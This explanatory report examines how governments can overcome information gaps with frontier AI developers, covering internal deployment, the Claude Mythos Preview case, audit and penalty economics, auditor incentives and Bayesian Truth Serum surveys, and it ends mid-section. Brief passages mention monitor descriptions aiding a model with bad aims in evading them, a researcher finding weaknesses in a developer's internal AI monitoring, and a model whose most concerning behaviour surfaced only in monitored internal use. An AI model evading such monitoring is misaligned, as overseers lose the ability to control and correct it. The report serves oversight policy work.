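# How governments can learn what AI developers know: audits, inspections, forecasts and incentives for honest reporting

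## What AI developers know that governments do not

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. A frontier developer chooses the training data, runs the safety tests, reads the results and often uses a new model in its own research before releasing it to customers. The officials who must decide whether that model needs rules start with only what the company publishes, what it tells them privately, and what they can work out from outside. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

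Governments have faced the same problem in other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. Drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of American and European rules from 2025, contrasts these requirements with AI regulation. It finds that AI companies have few duties while they develop a model or use it in-house, and that most duties begin only when they release it.

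### Three gaps

It helps to split what governments lack into three parts, because a remedy for one can do nothing for another.

Hidden facts are things that somebody at the company already knows, such as which unreleased models exist, how they scored on safety tests, what the company uses them for internally, and what has gone wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could report. The list includes the design, data and computing power of current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, and any evidence that a model can deceive people, help build weapons or break into computers.

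Hidden effort is the care a company takes, which an outsider cannot see directly. Insurers know the problem as moral hazard. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) models it with a company that can choose high or low effort and an insurer that would prefer high effort but cannot observe the choice. In simplified form, the company picks the effort level *a* that minimises

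c(a) + (1 − ρ) × L(a)

where c(a) is the cost of the effort, L(a) is the expected loss at that level of effort, and ρ is the share of the loss that somebody else pays. Suppose that extra care would cost a developer $10 million and cut the expected loss by $50 million. A company that bears the whole loss takes the care. A company that bears a tenth of it would spend $10 million to save $5 million, and does not bother. No insurer need be involved: if an accident could do more damage than the company could ever pay for, the public carries the rest. So a government might hold every test result and still not know how hard the testers looked.

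Some of what governments want to know, developers do not know either. Training a modern AI model adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical parameters, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that how the result works is still largely a mystery. They add that even when developers set the training objective for these models, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Uncertainty can remain even with good access to a developer. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent part of autumn 2026 inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to read the evidence. New research can narrow such gaps, but disclosure rules cannot close them because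 nobody has the answers to disclose.

### Why the hidden facts are hard to reach

Part of the secrecy is legitimate. Kwon and Casper accept that models, training methods and evaluation methods are real trade secrets, and that material in government hands can leak through transparency laws or security breaches. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds two concerns that go beyond commerce. If rivals learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, they could feel pressure to do the same. A description of how a company monitors its models would also help anyone trying to evade the monitors, including a model with bad aims. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, it said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could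 accelerate other AI developers".

Other motives for withholding information deserve less deference. Kolt and colleagues list reputational damage and legal liability alongside intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues concede that a confidential report may spare a company public embarrassment but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. When a company refuses to share information, an outsider has trouble telling which motive is behind the refusal, because the evidence is in the withheld material.

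Pressing companies harder for information can also backfire. A company that would have to hand over a bad test result may decide not to run the test, and then nobody learns what it would have shown. Kolt and colleagues raise this danger, as do Mulani and Whittlestone in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a 2023 plan for voluntary reports to the British government.

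Governments also need people who can understand what they receive. The British pilot would have had a staff of three: a policy manager and two subject experts. Mulani and Whittlestone thought that early access to finished models could not replace written reports, partly because the government then lacked the skill to run some of the tests itself. Capacity has grown since. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found weaknesses in the filters, which the companies then fixed. According to Kolt and colleagues, a government recipient needs not only technical skill but also security good enough to guard the material, the legal authority and resources to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially.

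The gap between what developers and governments know widens when systems change quickly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily on its own code through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system. If the company judges each change too small to matter, it does not have to report the changes between the quarterly summaries that California and New York require, and those summaries do not include the underlying test data.

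### Models that stay inside the company

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past development and in use, often with fewer restrictions than a public product. Companies run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them edit code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers any model that does sensitive work in-house, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too.

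Officials can learn a good deal about a public model without the developer's help, because users complain about it and researchers, journalists and competitors examine it. A model used only inside the company gets no such outside scrutiny. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and an argument over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but part of their account has public support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

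It is harder to establish how large the lead is in general. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post of November 2026, Brinton used a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index from late February to late September. The estimate is rough, and index points do not translate readily into things a model can do.

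The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects companies' internal models to get further ahead of their public ones. Releasing a model requires work on safeguards, interfaces, cloud partnerships and legal review, which slows research, and as progress speeds up, the same delay in months produces a larger difference in ability. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) therefore proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. The rule would let outsiders learn what the model can do by using it. It would also give more people access to a model that may be unsafe, but Patel replies that a model too unsafe for the public is far too unsafe to build the next one.

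### The jurisdiction problem

Regulators normally establish that an activity falls under their authority before they compel disclosure, judge compliance and enforce the law. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment makes the first step difficult. To show that a law covers a model, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for. But the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the model.

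The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. However, its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only systems that leave the developer's custody. If a company trained a very large model and kept it for its own research, the ban would not apply, and officials would not request anything because they would not know the model existed. This could go on for years, until an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

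Some of this circularity certainly comes from bad drafting. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act makes large frontier developers register, so the state at least knows whom to ask, although this was already fairly clear for the best-known companies. The register does not list their internal models, which officials cannot discover from outside. A legislature could also require companies to report any model that passes a mechanical threshold. Kwon and Casper suggest using the total computing power that a company uses to run the model, which is easier to verify than a vague standard such as "extensive" internal use but may track danger poorly. Even then, somebody has to notice when a company fails to report. Kwon and Casper concede that enforcement therefore faces the same problem, and that insiders may be the only reliable source.

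### Six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates all three gaps. Anthropic saw signs early in training that the model would be unusually capable. It arranged a 24-hour internal review, the company's first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave a limited group of partners access for cyber defence. On 7 April, it published its own account of the model and its tests in the *System Card* (2026).

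Six weeks passed between Anthropic's internal use of the new model and its published account of it. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, but the most capable model in the latest one was Claude Opus 4.6, which was significantly weaker. Some officials learned about the new model directly, because Anthropic gave it to outside testers that included government organisations. Anthropic had never before published an account in this form for a model without a general commercial release. The hidden facts came out fairly soon, but Anthropic chose when and in what form to release them.

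An outsider can say that a 24-hour review took place, but not much about whether it was thorough. The review did not settle the matter for Anthropic either. The company admitted in its documents that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that the long-running tasks that worried the company most were hard to test in advance. By the time the behaviour emerged, staff were using the model broadly, often with wider permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had, according to a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. An official who sat in on the whole review in February would have come away as reassured as Anthropic was.

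### The routes open to a government

A government can learn what AI developers know in three ways. It can rely on self-reporting. It can use direct assessment, which means conducting audits, inspections or forecasts itself or having someone else do so on its behalf. Or it can use incentive-based reporting and try to make it in developers' interest to be honest.

| Route | What it is | Hidden facts | Hidden effort | Shared uncertainty |
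|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | A developer tells the government or public about its own models, risks or incidents, by law or by choice | Yes, if the report is true | Only as the developer describes it | No |
| Audit | An outside body checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence, usually at set intervals | Yes, within the access it has | Yes, around the time of the check | Partly, through new tests |
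| Inspection | Officials enter or stay at a company with legal power to look for themselves | Yes | Yes, best if they stay | Partly, through new tests |
| Forecast | Somebody estimates future capabilities or the chance of harm from the evidence to hand | Only by inference | Hardly | Puts numbers on it |
| Incentive-based reporting | Rewards, fees or penalties make honest reporting the developer's most profitable choice | Yes, if the incentives work | Indirectly, if care lowers the fee | Pools opinions about it |

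Self-reporting looks like the cheapest option, and calls for it continue. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Charnock and colleagues grant that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check its reports, but they think the temptation is weak, because published commitments leave a written record that regulators can later hold against the company. That argument assumes that the truth eventually comes out, which may not happen with a model that never leaves the company.

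Auditors can examine a company's internal models if the company agrees. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. Auditors can also find things the developer did not know. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. An inspector could do the same work without the company's consent. Forecasts need the least cooperation, but inside data improves them, which is partly why Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers to report computing power.

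Trout argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that a government agency would find it expensive to estimate AI risks itself and "would struggle to collapse the information asymmetry" with companies that have far more resources. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds that public agencies lack both market discipline and money. Trout would instead pay experts, including developers, for honest risk estimates, and expects this to cost less and draw on more private knowledge than government estimates and inspections. It should also be safer, because a company could reveal how risky its secrets are without revealing the secrets.

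The claim is that direct assessment is inferior to paying developers to be honest because it is costly and leaves much of the gap open. Those two reasons alone don't establish the conclusion. An expensive, incomplete audit is still better than a cheap survey if the survey's answers are false, or if the respondents know as little as Anthropic did in February. Trout gives no cost figures for either approach, asks for more empirical tests of the payment scheme, and does not mean it to replace regulation entirely.

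## Economic theory: when audits and penalties make reports truthful

Trout contrasts paying developers for honesty with sending people to check on them. The older economic theory of enforcement treats the two as parts of one scheme, in which a regulator receives reports, pays to check some of them, and punishes companies for any that prove false. How much the regulator needs to check depends on how much a company would gain from lying and how much it would lose if caught.

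### Costly verification

Economists call verification costly when one party must pay for an audit to learn what the other knows. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two parties, such as a private firm and its investor, who share an uncertain income that only one of them can see. Before the income arrives, they agree which announced incomes will lead to an audit and how much one will pay the other in each case.

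A firm that reports its income and is not audited must owe a fixed sum. If the sum varied with the reported income, the firm would always report whichever unaudited income required the smallest payment. A firm that says it cannot pay the fixed sum must be audited, since otherwise every firm would say so. Under certain assumptions, the best arrangement of this kind looks like ordinary debt, where the firm pays what it promised and nobody inspects the books unless it defaults.

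In AI regulation, developers face a lighter burden if they report that their model is low-risk. By Townsend's logic, a regulator with a limited budget should therefore check those reports, because a developer has little reason to invent a serious danger and accept strict safeguards for it.

Townsend also found that random audits can work better than fixed ones. In an example with two possible incomes, high and low, the fixed scheme audits every firm that claims the low one. A high-income firm that lies loses everything, which is more than enough to deter it. The investor can therefore save part of the audit cost by checking only some of the low claims, and firms will still report honestly. Townsend called this a major criticism of the fixed scheme, and noted that government agencies already made the timing of bank audits somewhat random.

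### The honesty condition

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for how often a regulator must audit. Let *G* be what a developer gains by lying in a report, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit detects the lie, and *F* the penalty. A liar gains *G* and expects to pay *p* × *d* × *F*. Honesty is at least as profitable when

p × d × F ≥ G

so the regulator must audit at least a share G / (d × F) of the reports.

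Suppose that understating a model's risk saves a developer $200 million, perhaps by sparing it months of extra safeguards. If the penalty is $1.5 billion and audits never miss a lie, the regulator must audit 13.3% of reports (200/1,500) to remove the gain from lying. If audits catch only half the lies, the figure doubles to 26.7%. With a $3 million penalty, in the range of the caps in recent American state laws, no audit rate is enough, because even a developer certain to be caught would pay only $3 million for a lie worth $200 million.

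| Penalty the developer would really pay | Chance that an audit detects the lie | Share of reports to audit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 100% | 13.3% |
| $1.5 billion | 50% | 26.7% |
| $1.5 billion | 10% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| $500 million | 100% | 40% |
| $500 million | 50% | 80% |
| $3 million | 100% | Impossible (over 100%) |

If five developers each filed four reports a year, an audit rate of 13.3% would mean only about three audits a year, as long as no developer could predict which reports the regulator would pick. Making audits good enough to expose lies is harder than doing enough of them. If an audit has only a 10% chance of exposing the lie, auditing every report still leaves an expected penalty of $150 million, which is less than the gain from lying. For questions that nobody can yet check, such as the chance of a future catastrophe, the probability that an audit exposes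 a lie (*d*) is close to zero. This explains the interest in schemes like the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey payment rule that can reward honesty even when nobody can check the truth.

These figures assume that the developer keeps its $200 million after an audit exposes the lie, for instance because it has already released the model and won the customers. If the regulator can also take back the gain, the developer would lose $1.7 billion and the necessary audit rate falls to 11.8%. Recovering the gain matters much more when the penalty is small. With a $3 million fine, recovering the gain would barely make honesty more profitable than lying if the regulator audited about 98.5% of reports and never missed a lie.

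Doubling the penalty *F* halves the audit rate required, so a higher penalty can replace some audits. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) conclude, as earlier economists did, that the fine for offenders who don't report themselves should be as large as possible, because collecting a fine takes far fewer resources than an audit. In their model, the fine is limited by the offender's wealth.

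### What the simple condition leaves out

Besides fines, a company that lies risks lawsuits from injured parties and the loss of customers, staff and officials' trust. Suppose a scandal would cost a developer $2 billion, and there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out without any audit, through an accident or an employee. The expected loss is then $200 million, which is enough to cancel the gain from lying even without a regulator. But the expected loss falls in proportion to the chance of exposure, which may be far lower for a model that never leaves the company.

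Repeated reporting can both deter lying and make lies easier to hide. A developer caught in one lie can expect the regulator to audit everything it files afterward, so a single lie puts years of light auditing at risk. But a developer that files four reports a year also learns what auditors look for and what they tend to miss.

Mistakes by auditors push the required rate up. False accusations weaken the incentive to be honest, because an honest company then risks the penalty too. Adapting Kaplow and Shavell's formula for mistakes, the condition becomes

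p × F × (1 − m − w) ≥ G

where *m* is the share of lies that an audit misses and *w* is the share of honest reports that it wrongly condemns. If audits miss half the lies and condemn a tenth of honest reports, the developer in the example stays honest only if the regulator audits a third of all reports, up from 26.7%.

Companies may also misjudge their chance of being penalized, so combining a high fine with rare audits works only if a company believes that the fine is high and that audits happen. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the field, has separate sections on mistakes, repeat offenders and imperfect knowledge of the probability and size of penalties.

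A more basic difficulty is that some companies are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay for the harm they might cause. *F* is effectively limited to what the company can pay. For a start-up with assets of $500 million, a $1.5 billion fine is no worse than a $500 million one, so the regulator must audit 40% of its reports instead of 13.3%. If its assets are below $200 million and it can keep the gain from being seized, no fine will deter it. The largest developers could pay a $1.5 billion fine but might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and a penalty imposed afterwards adds no deterrent if the catastrophe has already bankrupted the company. The lie therefore has to be found and penalized before any harm occurs, and lawsuits usually come too late to do that.

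Prison can raise penalties beyond what a company's assets could cover. Kaplow and Shavell add it to fines for people who conceal what they have done. In their basic model, the threat leads the guilty to report themselves, so the state never bears the cost of imprisoning anyone. For an AI company, the threat would have to apply to the individuals who sign the reports.

### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

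Kaplow and Shavell propose that when a company admits breaking a rule, the regulator should charge it the penalty it could have expected if it had kept quiet, or very slightly less. If the chance of an audit is 20%, audits always detect violations, and the full penalty is $1.5 billion, an offender that keeps quiet will pay $300 million on average, so the regulator should let a company that comes forward settle for $300 million.

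The 80% discount doesn't encourage companies to break the rules, because a company deciding whether to break one faces the same expected cost of $300 million with or without the discount. But self-reporting reduces the number of audits the regulator has to do. Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have broken the rule and that each audit costs $5 million. Without self-reporting, a 20% audit rate means 20 audits, which cost $100 million. If the 30 offenders come forward, the regulator only has to audit 20% of the other 70, which means 14 audits and $70 million. Offenders that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty.

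When offences differ in seriousness, the best scheme bases a company's chance of an audit on what it admits. As in Townsend's model, companies that report no violation face the highest chance. That chance falls as the admitted violation gets worse, and reaches zero for companies that confess to the most harmful acts.

Kaplow and Shavell note that if auditors make mistakes, every company the regulator punishes for a false report under this scheme is innocent, because all the guilty have confessed. The regulator must still keep auditing and punishing, since the guilty confess only because they expect it to. An agency would find this hard to defend to a legislature, and a budget office might well cut the audits after years in which they caught no one guilty.

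How much money self-reporting saves depends on the method of enforcement. If officials know that some company's model carried out a cyberattack but not whose model it was, one confession ends the investigation. If they already post observers to watch for violations, confessions may save nothing. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of traffic police, who must stay at the roadside to catch other drivers even if some drivers announce in advance that they will speed. Similarly, a developer's candor may make work easier for an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, but the evaluator is still needed. Processing reports also costs money, which can exceed the savings for minor violations. However, a prompt report can do more than make an audit unnecessary. Early warning of a toxic spill, for example, lets officials limit the damage.

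In practice, many offenders do not report themselves, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest that real discounts are often too small. With a 10% discount in the example above, a company would pay a certain $1.35 billion to avoid an expected $300 million. Some companies underestimate the penalty or do not know that they have broken a rule, such as a firm that does not realize a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. Others know that they are unusually hard to catch. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will discover a problem with an internal model, its expected penalty for staying silent is $75 million, so it has no financial reason to report the problem and settle for $300 million. A discount based on the average chance of detection therefore tends to fail to prompt reports of the violations that are easiest to hide.

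### Why silence can look bad

Another line of theory holds that companies will reveal what they know even if no one offers them a discount. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may keep quiet, but cannot lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so might as well reveal the true number.

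Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples was a regulated firm trying to sway its regulator. The firm chooses which data to present. If the regulator is extremely sceptical and assumes that anything missing is as unfavourable as it could be, the firm does best by disclosing everything.

If this held for frontier AI, governments would hardly need disclosure rules. They would still need some way to stop companies lying, because both arguments assume that every statement is true or that checking it costs almost nothing. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's statement that its model scored 40% on a test is closer to the diamond's weight, and so easier to check, than a statement that the model is safe,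 which is closer to the doctor's claim.

The argument also requires the audience to know that the company has something to tell. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption he described as extreme. Outsiders usually cannot verify this for an AI developer. Suppose there are 100 developers whose models are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and half of them have run a test that shows which. The 25 with good results publish them. The other 75 stay silent: 25 have bad results, and 50 never ran the test, half of whose models are dangerous. A regulator should therefore put the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous at 50 in 75, or two in three, whereas a published bad result would make it certain. A developer with a bad result gains by keeping quiet, because the regulator cannot distinguish it from those that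 never ran the test.

If publishing a result would also reveal trade secrets, a developer may withhold it even when it is fairly good, so the regulator can no longer assume that an undisclosed result is the worst possible. Regulators can also review only a limited amount of data. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, and found that the seller presents the most favourable items. Similarly, if a developer had 40 test results and the regulator had time to review five, the developer would submit the best five. The regulator could infer that the other 35 were no better than the worst of those five, but not how bad they were.

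Two more conditions of Grossman's argument look doubtful for AI. The first is that the seller always wants buyers to think better of the product. An AI developer may want investors to believe its model is extremely capable and regulators to believe it is not. The second is that the sceptical audience can act on its suspicion. A buyer can refuse to buy an unlabelled box, but a regulator generally needs legal grounds to restrict a model, and it cannot treat a company's silence as a bad sign if it does not know the model exists.

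### Who gives auditors a reason to look

Real auditors choose how much to spend on tools and staff, though this section has so far treated them only as a probability of detection. A government that cannot judge their work may pay for audits that find nothing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem with game theory. The published version (Bova, 2024) has the same structure but calls the private checkers auditors instead of regulators.

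AI companies in the model race to develop a new capability. Cutting corners on safety makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Each company faces an auditor who has already chosen to be good or poor. In the main example, a good auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time and a poor one never does. Before any government payment, a good auditor loses 1 unit of money and a poor one breaks even. Companies can see which kind they face, but the government cannot. Some companies are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only when they face a good auditor. Over time, auditors and companies copy their most successful peers.

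A flat payment to every auditor changes nothing, since poor auditing still costs less than good auditing. A bounty for each unsafe company that an auditor catches also does little, because companies behave well in front of good auditors, who then catch nobody and earn no bounty. Those auditors stop auditing well, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and co-authors found that bounties had a negligible effect on both auditors and companies, and that larger bounties did not help.

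Their preferred scheme pays every auditor a fee and withdraws it if the government later discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. They call these payments "Vigilant Incentives". With a payment of 1.2 units under either scheme, their formulas give these net earnings:

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Withdrawable fee: good auditor | Withdrawable fee: poor auditor |
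|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The most important row is the top one, where companies respond to the quality of the audit. There, the bounty leaves a good auditor worse off than a poor one, while the withdrawable fee leaves the good auditor better off. The fee only has to exceed the extra cost of doing a good audit, which is 1 unit here. The auditor earns the fee for deterring violations, even in a year when there are none to find.

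The bottom row shows why the remedy is incomplete. Once every company is safe, poor auditors earn more than good ones because they keep the fee without doing the work. Some auditors then lower their standards, and unsafe behaviour can return. The middle row shows that the fee does not reward good audits when companies ignore them.

Several assumptions limit what a government can learn from these results. The simulations have 50 companies, while frontier AI has a handful, and the benefit of paying auditors was weaker with about ten. The 2023 paper also notes that large AI companies may plan ahead more and imitate each other less than in the model. The bounties would still fail, since they also fail when everyone reasons perfectly. A greater worry is that the fee can be withdrawn only if somebody discovers the auditor's failure, so a poor auditor keeps the money if a company's unsafe behaviour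 stays hidden. Auditors may also refuse to join a scheme in which one missed violation could ruin them.

Bova distinguishes bounties for auditors from the bug bounties that technology companies offer to people who find flaws in their software. Bug bounties seem to work well, partly because companies pay them voluntarily and are not punished for the flaws. If a regulator began to penalise companies on the basis of bug reports, bug bounties would become like bounties for auditors. Bounties could also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, particularly when there is little real misconduct to report.

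The model also compares private auditors with a government that inspects companies itself. At the same 60% detection rate, the government deters more unsafe behaviour because it never lowers its standards. Bova and colleagues nevertheless favour private auditors when the level of risk is uncertain. In the model, a government inspector keeps punishing companies even where society would gain from faster development, whereas private auditors stop investing there because it is no longer profitable. That advantage shrinks if AI accidents mostly hurt outsiders. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough, as it would be for catastrophic risks.

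### Substitutes or complements

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator does not need to audit companies that report their own violations. But the most a company will pay to settle is the audit probability times the penalty, which falls to zero if the company expects no audits. Self-reporting can therefore reduce the number of audits, but the government must remain able and willing to conduct them. The voluntary disclosure models also depend on checking, because a regulator can infer bad news from a company's silence only if companies cannot lie.

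Bova and co-authors also describe private audits and government monitoring as complements. The government has to know enough about advanced AI, and see enough of what companies do, to notice when an auditor has failed. It therefore still has to pay for its own experts when it hires auditors.

One important exception is that a better audit can lead a developer to disclose less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, the effect of one source of information on another party's willingness to disclose depends on whether hiding or revealing information is costly. Suppose that a developer has bad news and faces a penalty for concealing it. A better outside audit makes the truth more likely to emerge anyway, so the developer gains less from concealment and discloses more. Now suppose that the developer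 has fairly good news that would be expensive to publish. It can avoid that expense by leaving the audit to establish that the model is fine, so a better audit leads to less disclosure. The government can then end up worse informed than before the audit improved.

Frontier developers face both penalties for concealing information and commercial losses from publishing it. The penalties tend to make audits and self-reports reinforce each other, while the commercial losses tend to have the opposite effect. A government can reduce those losses by accepting reports in confidence, which protects trade secrets from competitors and still gives auditors reports to check.

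## Economic theory: paying for honest risk estimates

An audit can deter a lie only if it might expose the lie. Suppose a developer tells the government that its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but privately believes the figure is 5%. To prove the lie, an auditor would have to find a record of that belief, because a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with both figures. Trout designed the 2024 proposal for statements like this. The government cannot compare people's estimates with the truth, so it would compare them with one another and base payments on the results.

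### A fee for every training run

Trout borrows the outline from nuclear power. The US government agreed to cover some of nuclear operators' liability for accidents, and charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power output. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more carefully. Trout wants the fee to depend on the risk itself.

The programme would run in a cycle of about a year:

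1. Every developer that trains models above a set amount of effective compute must join. Effective compute is the number of calculations in a training run, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. A government agency estimates how much damage various disasters would do.
3. The government surveys experts on how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size. Most respondents have no stake in the answer, but any developer that wants to train a frontier model that year must take part.
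4. The government pays respondents under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule that rewards answers more common than respondents predicted.
5. The government sets the year's fees from the results, and developers pay for each training run. In return, the government takes over their liability for disasters that no insurer could cover.

Suppose the survey puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.05% for a training run of a certain size. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $500 million. The developer pays it before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't matter that the developer could never pay $1 trillion after a disaster. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who study taxes on AI risk, stress that such taxes are hard to apply when developers have limited liability or disagree with the rest of society about the danger. Charging the fee in advance deals with limited liability but not with the disagreement,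 because a developer paid to report honestly may still sincerely and mistakenly think the danger is tiny.

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research. Developers would contribute to projects of their choice, and the government would top up each project until its total reached (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where c₁, c₂, … are the separate contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Officials would also learn which research several developers thought worth paying for.

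Trout expects the survey to be cheaper than government estimates and inspections because respondents would compete to give the most informative answers. It would also collect what rival developers and independent experts know, and Trout thinks it would make relations between developers and officials more cooperative. A percentage reveals none of a developer's secrets, which is good for security, but it also does little to help an official who wants to know which safeguard to fix.

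The indemnity can also weaken a developer's incentive to take care. The developer in the earlier example could spend $10 million on care to cut the expected loss by $50 million. Once the government has taken over the loss, the developer gains from that care only if its fee falls by more than $10 million. Yet Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, so two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee, even if one was much more careless. Trout criticises the nuclear fee for the same fault. Trout also mentions individualised fees, which could reward care. But respondents would then have to judge how careful each developer is, and outside experts can hardly do that unless somebody audits or inspects the companies and shares the findings with them.

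### How the Bayesian Truth Serum pays for honesty

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the rule in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Prelec's MIT laboratory has since applied it to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer. Someone who picks answer *k* receives the score

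ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where

- x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who picked answer *k*
- ȳₖ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean: multiply all *n* predictions together and take the *n*th root)
- yⱼ is this respondent's own prediction of the share who would pick answer *j*, and x̄ⱼ is the share who did
- Σⱼ means adding up over all the possible answers
- α is a positive number that sets the weight of the second part
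- ln is the natural logarithm, which is positive for numbers above 1 and negative for numbers below 1.

The first part, the information score, rewards answers that are surprisingly common. The second part penalises bad predictions and is zero for a perfect prediction.

Suppose the survey asks for the chance of a certain disaster and offers two answers, "1% or more" and "under 1%". Respondents predict on average that 20% will choose "1% or more", but 30% do. The "1% or more" answer earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405. The other answer earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134, even though 70% of respondents chose it. A respondent who predicted a split of 20% to 80% also loses 0.028 × α for being slightly wrong.

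The rule favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen something alarming will suspect that other experts have seen it too, and will expect a higher share of alarmed answers than an expert who has seen nothing would. The alarmed expert therefore expects the group to underestimate how common alarm is, and so expects to do better by answering "1% or more".

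The numbers can be worked through in a small case. Suppose experts start out thinking that the danger is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, 60% of them come across alarming evidence. If it is low, only 20% do. An expert with alarming evidence honestly believes "1% or more", one with reassuring evidence honestly believes "under 1%", and everyone else tells the truth. These are the information scores that each kind of expert can expect:

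| Expert's own evidence | Share the expert expects to say "1% or more" | Expected score if honest | Expected score if lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50% | 0.110 | −0.194 |
| Reassuring | 33% | 0.047 | −0.280 |

Both kinds do better by telling the truth, and the government never needs to find out how high the danger really is.

### Outbidding a developer's interest in lying

Unlike an independent expert, a developer has a reason to lie, because a low estimate means a low fee. Trout accepts that developers would expect one another to understate the risks. One remedy is to make the payments very large.

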